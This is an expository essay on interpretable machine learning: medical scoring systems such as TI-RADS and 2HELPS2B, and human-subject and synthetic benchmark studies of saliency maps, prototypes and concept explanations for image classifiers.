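TI-RADS, which the American College of Radiology published in its current form in 2017, helps doctors decide whether to biopsy a thyroid lump. A radiologist uses an ultrasound image to grade the lump's composition, brightness, shape, margin and bright spots. A solid lump gets 2 points, for example, and one that is taller than it is wide gets 3. The total determines a risk level, which sets how large the lump must be before the guideline recommends a biopsy.

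The points are easy to add up, but radiologists can disagree about which features they see. Suppose two radiologists examine a lump 1.2 cm across. Both see that it is solid and darker than the surrounding tissue, which gives it 4 points. With that score, the guideline recommends a biopsy only if the lump is at least 1.5 cm across. If the second radiologist also sees tiny bright spots, she adds 3 points. The threshold at 7 points is 1 cm, so the guideline now recommends a biopsy. In 2018, Jenny Hoang and colleagues found that radiologists' agreement was only fair to moderate for most of these features, though it was better for shape.

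Mateusz Buda and colleagues tested a deep network on this decision in 2019, with 99 lumps of which 15 were cancerous. The network recommended a biopsy for 13 of the 15, as did a panel of three experts who used TI-RADS. It correctly advised against one for 44 of the 84 harmless lumps, compared with 43 for the panel. This is close to a fair comparison, and it shows no loss of accuracy from using the readable score. But with so few cancers, a single lump changes the detection rate by almost seven percentage points. The panel members were also experts, and most of the other radiologists in the study did worse with the score than the network did. A hospital without such experts would have to compare the network with its own radiologists.

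The two seizure models have different purposes, although they look similar. Ustun and Rudin's method produced 2HELPS2B, a score that estimates the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure. It has six lines, five worth one point and one worth two. A patient with sharp waves that repeat on one side of the brain gets one point, and another if the waves occur more than twice a second. These two points mean a risk of 26.9%, and an earlier seizure would raise it to 50%. Neurologists identify the wave patterns, and the earlier seizure is taken from the patient's history.

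ProtoPMed-EEG, by Alina Barnett and colleagues, compares a short stretch of a recording with stored examples and assigns it to one of six categories, such as a seizure or one-sided repeating waves. It classifies what is happening now, while 2HELPS2B predicts what may happen later, so comparing their accuracy would be meaningless. One could instead use the network to fill in the 2HELPS2B card. The network's categories cover most of one line, but not the brief rhythmic bursts that are worth two points, the frequency of the waves or the patient's history, so a neurologist would still have to supply most of the score.

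AsymMirai can be compared directly with Mirai, but both are neural networks. Mirai, which Adam Yala and colleagues published in 2021, estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from her mammograms. In 2024, Jon Donnelly and colleagues built AsymMirai by keeping Mirai's early layers and replacing the rest with a comparison of the left and right breasts. AsymMirai finds where the activations for the two sides differ most and bases its risk estimate on the size of that difference. It can therefore show a radiologist the area that determined its estimate.

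On the same patients, Mirai ranked a woman who developed cancer within a year above one who did not 84% of the time, and AsymMirai did so 79% of the time. Over five years, the figures were 71% and 66%. The five-point loss is modest for a model that discards almost everything except one comparison, but it occurred on a noisy problem, where the Rashomon argument should have a better chance of applying. The loss doesn't refute the argument, since a different readable model might do better.

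AsymMirai's last step is as short as any scorecard, but its main input is a difference between activations that no radiologist could calculate. A scoring system for the same task would need radiologists to grade the asymmetry by eye. Comparing the two on the same patients would show how much of AsymMirai's accuracy depends on differences that people can see.

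## Tests on people and on images with known answers

Counting a model's concepts or weights can show that it is short, but not that anyone understands it. To find that out, researchers give people a task that should be easier if the explanation has taught them something about the model. Four kinds of task are common:

| Task | What the participant does |
|---|---|
| Predict the output | Guess what the model will answer for an image |
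| Judge the output | Decide whether an answer is right, or pick the right one from several |
| Correct the model | Notice a mistake and make a better decision |
| Name a unit | Say what a neuron, direction or prototype responds to |

An explanation can do well on some of these tasks because it is plausible, even if it isn't faithful. Suppose a network recognises a species by the branch in the picture, but its map always marks the bird's head. In 80 of 100 photographs, the head and the branch point to the same species. A participant who trusts the map and goes by the head will predict the network's answer correctly 80 times. Only the other 20 photographs reveal her mistake, so a good test needs many cases in which the plausible reason and the network's actual reason lead to different answers.

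An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a list of all a network's weights would be entirely faithful but too complicated for a person to use.

### Predicting a network from its maps

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant saw five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, a saliency map for each image. The participant then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps, and repeated the procedure twice with other images. If the maps had been shown during the test, a method that coloured its maps red for one answer and blue for the other would have got a perfect score without explaining anything. A control group saw maps that marked whatever stood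 out in the picture, regardless of the network.

People predicted a network's answers on three problems. One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves into two plant families that lay people find hard to tell apart. The third, a ResNet-50, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the two animal problems, the network had misclassified half of the images, so knowing the right answer didn't help people predict the network's answer. The table averages the three rounds, and guessing would give 50%.

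| Map during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM helped a great deal with the huskies, where it was enough to know which part of the picture the model used. None of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when the marked regions look alike for both classes, because a map can mark the foxes' ears without showing what about them mattered. Maps were less useful on problems where the marked regions measured as more similar, which supports this explanation, but there were only three problems and they differed in many other ways.

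Maps that appeared more faithful in a deletion test were not more useful, and if anything were slightly less useful. However, the test results may have depended on how the missing pixels were filled in.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell when to believe a network's answer, which is a different skill from predicting it. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in total, comparing two kinds of map, Grad-CAM and BagNet, with two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. For the bird photographs, they hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

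In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right.

| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

Participants accepted most of the wrong answers with every method, so the explanations were poor at exposing mistakes. Kim and colleagues call this tendency to accept wrong answers confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust a model. The results don't quite show that, because no group judged answers without explanations, and people might accept most of what a computer tells them anyway.

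In the other task, participants saw explanations for four species and chose the one they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the network had classified the bird correctly, participants were right 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Grad-CAM did best on this task, although it did much worse than BagNet and ProtoPNet on the first.

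When the network was wrong, participants with Grad-CAM identified the right species only 26.4% of the time, no better than guessing, but they identified the species the network had chosen 53.6% of the time. The maps evidently helped them work out the network's choice but gave them almost no information about whether it was correct. The maps could still be faithful to the network, but they are little help to someone who needs to catch its errors.

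BagNet's results show that even an exact explanation can be hard to use. The network chooses the species whose map has the highest total, so participants could identify its choice by finding the reddest of four maps. They succeeded for only 50.4% of the birds it classified correctly and 30.0% of those it misclassified, probably because the maps looked too similar.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the prototypes looked to the image parts matched with them. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's own scores was only 0.06. They found no significant relation for ProtoPNet either, though its scores are harder to compare across images. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so the tree structure probably didn't confuse them. Hidden cues such as traces of compression could explain why the ratings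 and scores differ, but this experiment doesn't identify the cause.

Participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 once they had seen their results. On average, they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

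In these comparisons, participants judged only the last two steps of ProtoTree's decisions, because the full model, with 511 branching points and up to ten steps to an answer, overwhelmed people in pilot studies. They also didn't see most of ProtoPNet's numbers. Colin and colleagues argue that complexity is an important property of an explanation, so removing it makes the comparison unfair. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the activation values and grouping the prototypes by class doesn't match how many of these networks decide. It also calls detailed ratings of vague qualities unreliable. A test with the full explanations would answer Colin and colleagues' objection and part of the 2023 paper's, but it might mainly measure how quickly people give up.

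### Eight, sixteen or thirty-two concepts

Concepts have names, so they might avoid the trouble people have with maps and prototypes. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested this with 125 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at ten photographs of scenes and, for each one, ticked the concepts they saw from a list. Software showed the total weight of the ticked concepts for each of four possible classes, and participants then guessed the network's answer. Another group saw ten example photographs per class instead of concepts.

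| Explanation | Concepts in the photograph that people found | Median time per photograph | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

In the last column, the prediction of a participant in the concept groups is the class with the highest total. The study used only photographs for which the true concept labels gave the network's answer, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The software did the arithmetic, so all the errors in that column came from misidentified concepts. The recidivism card mostly avoids this problem because clerks have already recorded its inputs.

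The concepts weren't much better than example photographs, and with 32 concepts people needed four times as long. When participants weighed the number of concepts against the accuracy of the explanation, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. The paper recommends fewer than 32, which is reasonable for people who have to check every concept, but the limit needn't apply to a birdwatcher who checks only the three concepts that decided an answer. The participants also weren't experts, and a radiologist would probably recognise the terms of her field more reliably.

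Concepts can be hard for software to recognise too. In the paper, simple classifiers were trained on a network's activations and scored on how well they recognised each concept or class, with 100% as the maximum. The median score was 2.3% for bird attributes and 65.9% for bird species. An explanation of the form "it has this attribute, so it must be that species" may therefore use a harder judgement to support an easier one.

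### Naming what a unit responds to

Researchers usually test features found inside a network by checking whether people can see what a group of pictures has in common. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had 38 volunteers rate how interpretable the directions in their FaCT network were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each question showed the ten pictures that most activated a direction. The study compared 200 directions with 60 neurons from an ordinary B-cos network. Ten groups of participants answered 46 questions each, and nobody saw the same direction both with and without maps.

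The directions received far higher ratings than the neurons. Adding maps raised the ratings of directions from early layers by about half a point on average. One that responded to plain backgrounds gained three points, presumably because people without a map had looked at the objects in the pictures instead. However, the chart of this comparison covers only directions that averaged 2.5 or less without maps. Scores picked for being low tend to rise when measured again, so part of the gain may not come from the maps. With about four people in each group, one generous rater could also make a large difference.

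A rating shows that a direction seems to have a meaning, but not that people agree on the meaning or could use it. Elisha and colleagues came closer to testing this for ConEx, their method for naming the regions of a map. They showed 58 people a photograph with one concept highlighted and asked them to match it with one of five candidates from the same class. Participants also said which candidates they recognised as a concept. The study compared ConEx with methods including ACE and MCD, two earlier ones that discover concepts without labels.

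| Method | Correct match | Recognisable concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

People recognised more of MCD's concepts than of ACE's but matched fewer of them correctly, although the difference in recognition was not statistically significant. If that difference is real, a concept can seem clear to people who then fail to identify it in a new picture. Participants could choose up to three candidates, so they may have scored well above 20% by guessing. Even perfect matching would show only that people see the same thing in two pictures, not that the network used it.

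### Apartment prices and a common scale

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind on tabular data. They asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Their first experiment had 1,250 participants, who all saw the same eight facts about each apartment.

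Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best, as expected from the argument for sparsity. Seeing eight weights gave no clear advantage over seeing none. But seeing the weights did not help people decide when to follow the model, and it made them worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd inputs.

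It would be useful to put these results on the same scale as those for images. One could express each accuracy as a share of the distance between guessing and perfection:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Grad-CAM then gets (0.825 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.65 for the huskies and (0.712 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.62 for choosing among four species, and the explanations with eight concepts get 0.53. These scores are hard to compare because people with no map already scored 0.23 on the huskies, example photographs alone scored 0.47 in the concept study, and HIVE had no such baseline. The apartment study measured errors in dollars, which have no obvious chance level.

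Colin and colleagues instead divide accuracy with an explanation by accuracy without one, which gives 1.34 for Grad-CAM on the huskies. One could calculate a similar ratio of errors for the apartments, but it would still depend on how well people guess unaided, and most people know that larger apartments cost more. The apartment participants could also look at the weights while they answered, whereas Colin and colleagues removed the maps before the test.

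The directions of the effects can be compared across these studies, but not their sizes. Short explanations were easier to work with in both the apartment and the concept studies, and even seeing the weights of a two-feature model did not make people good at catching its mistakes. This is a reason not to assume that scoring systems would pass the tests that image explanations fail. To compare them properly, one could give doctors the same mammograms with either the breast cancer card or a network's explanation, and include cases that each model gets wrong.

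### Clinicians and a biased model

Most of these participants were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. Clinicians know more about the images and have more reason to object to a bad explanation. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians read case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patients' breathing failure. Some cases included a model's diagnosis, and about half of the clinicians also saw a heat map with each of these diagnoses.

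| Help from the model | Change in accuracy without maps (percentage points) | Change with maps (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The changes are relative to the 73.0% that clinicians achieved without a model. The researchers made the biased model systematically wrong, for example by having it favour pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians should have been able to notice the problem when a map marked something irrelevant, but the reported 2.3-point benefit of showing maps with the biased model was not statistically significant, and it was far smaller than the loss from following that model.

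A 2025 study by Tirtha Chanda and colleagues was somewhat more favourable. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 pictures of melanomas and harmless moles while a device tracked their eye movements. One system gave only a diagnosis, and the other also explained it in terms dermatologists use. The explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, which is less than half a picture out of 16. This fits the idea that named attributes help more than bare maps do, but the two studies differ too much to test it.

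### Drawn birds with removable parts

Experiments with people cannot easily distinguish a bad explanation from a reader's failure to understand a good one. Synthetic benchmarks avoid this problem by leaving people out. In 2023, Robin Hesse, Simone Schaub-Meyer and Stefan Roth introduced FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds in 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Software can redraw a bird without its tail, leaving no hole or grey square. The training pictures also include birds with missing parts, so the redrawn picture resembles ones the network was trained on.

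To score a map, the benchmark adds up its values over each part and compares the totals with what happens when that part disappears. Here is an invented example:

| Part | Fall in the network's score without it | Map's total for the part |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4 | 0.20 |
| Wings | 3 | 0.40 |
| Tail | 2 | 0.25 |
| Feet | 1 | 0.10 |
| Eyes | 0 | 0.05 |

By effect, the order is beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes. The map puts the wings first, the tail second and the beak third. The ranks of the five parts differ by 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the rank correlation is

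1 − 6 × (2² + 1² + 1²) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7

The benchmark calls this property correctness and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, so 0.7 becomes 0.85 and a random order scores 0.5 on average. Completeness tests, among other things, whether the network's answer stays the same when only the parts marked as important remain, and changes when those parts are removed. Contrastivity compares the explanations for two other species that share different parts with the bird. If one shares its beak and the other its tail, the explanation for the first should give the beak more weight than the explanation for the second does.

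Elisha and colleagues report these scores for a ResNet-50 on 500 drawn birds. Their table includes RISE, which averages the network's outputs over randomly masked images; Score-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM; and IIA, which extends integrated gradients to the network's inner layers.

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
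| Score-CAM | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| IIA | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

ConEx, which builds its map from concepts, came first on all three measures. But Elisha and colleagues gave it the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail as its concepts, the same five parts that the benchmark scores, while the other methods worked from pixels and activations. If they used the original scaling, a correctness of 0.64 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.28. Most of the methods would then have ordered the parts little better than chance, even though several distinguished well between species.

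A ranking on drawn birds may also not hold for photographs. The drawn species differ only in their parts, while photographs of different species can also differ in colour balance, compression or habitat. Because the benchmark removes the whole beak, it can't test whether an explanation identifies what about the beak mattered.

Even the known answers depend on how importance is defined. Suppose a network recognises a species if it sees either the right beak or the right tail. Removing one of them changes nothing, but removing both stops the network from recognising the species. If importance is measured by removing one part at a time, neither part counts as important, and an explanation that sensibly gives them equal credit scores badly. Such redundant evidence is probably common in photographs, where a bird's head, wings and background often all suggest the same species.

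Colin and colleagues describe an earlier study that tested people on generated pictures, so the researchers knew which attributes biased the model. Participants had to find those attributes, and neither concept-based explanations nor counterfactual images helped them more than having no explanation.

### Judging explanations by their use

These results suggest an objection to the whole approach, that an explanation's score depends on how well it happens to suit the task. Grad-CAM did best when the answer was a patch of snow but did not help with the foxes. In HIVE, its rank changed between two tasks that used the same kind of birds. A researcher who wanted a favourable result could probably find a task that gave one.

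Colin and colleagues accept that usefulness varies and argue that explanations should be judged by what people need them for, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had recommended. A developer looking for a biased background, for example, may want a map, while a birdwatcher who disputes an identification needs attributes. This is a good reply, but it makes most of the existing evidence less relevant, since online workers sorting images of foxes don't have the same needs as developers or birdwatchers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal test would involve experts or the actual users of an application.

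Testing whether an explanation is useful also can't entirely replace testing whether it is faithful to the model. Suppose a doctor is right 73% of the time and a model is right 90% of the time. An explanation that persuaded her to accept every answer from the model would raise her accuracy to 90%, and would count as a success in a trial. If the model were then used at a hospital where it was right only 50% of the time, the same explanation would lower her accuracy to 50%. A trial can reveal this problem only if it includes cases where the model is wrong and the doctor, on her own, would have been right.
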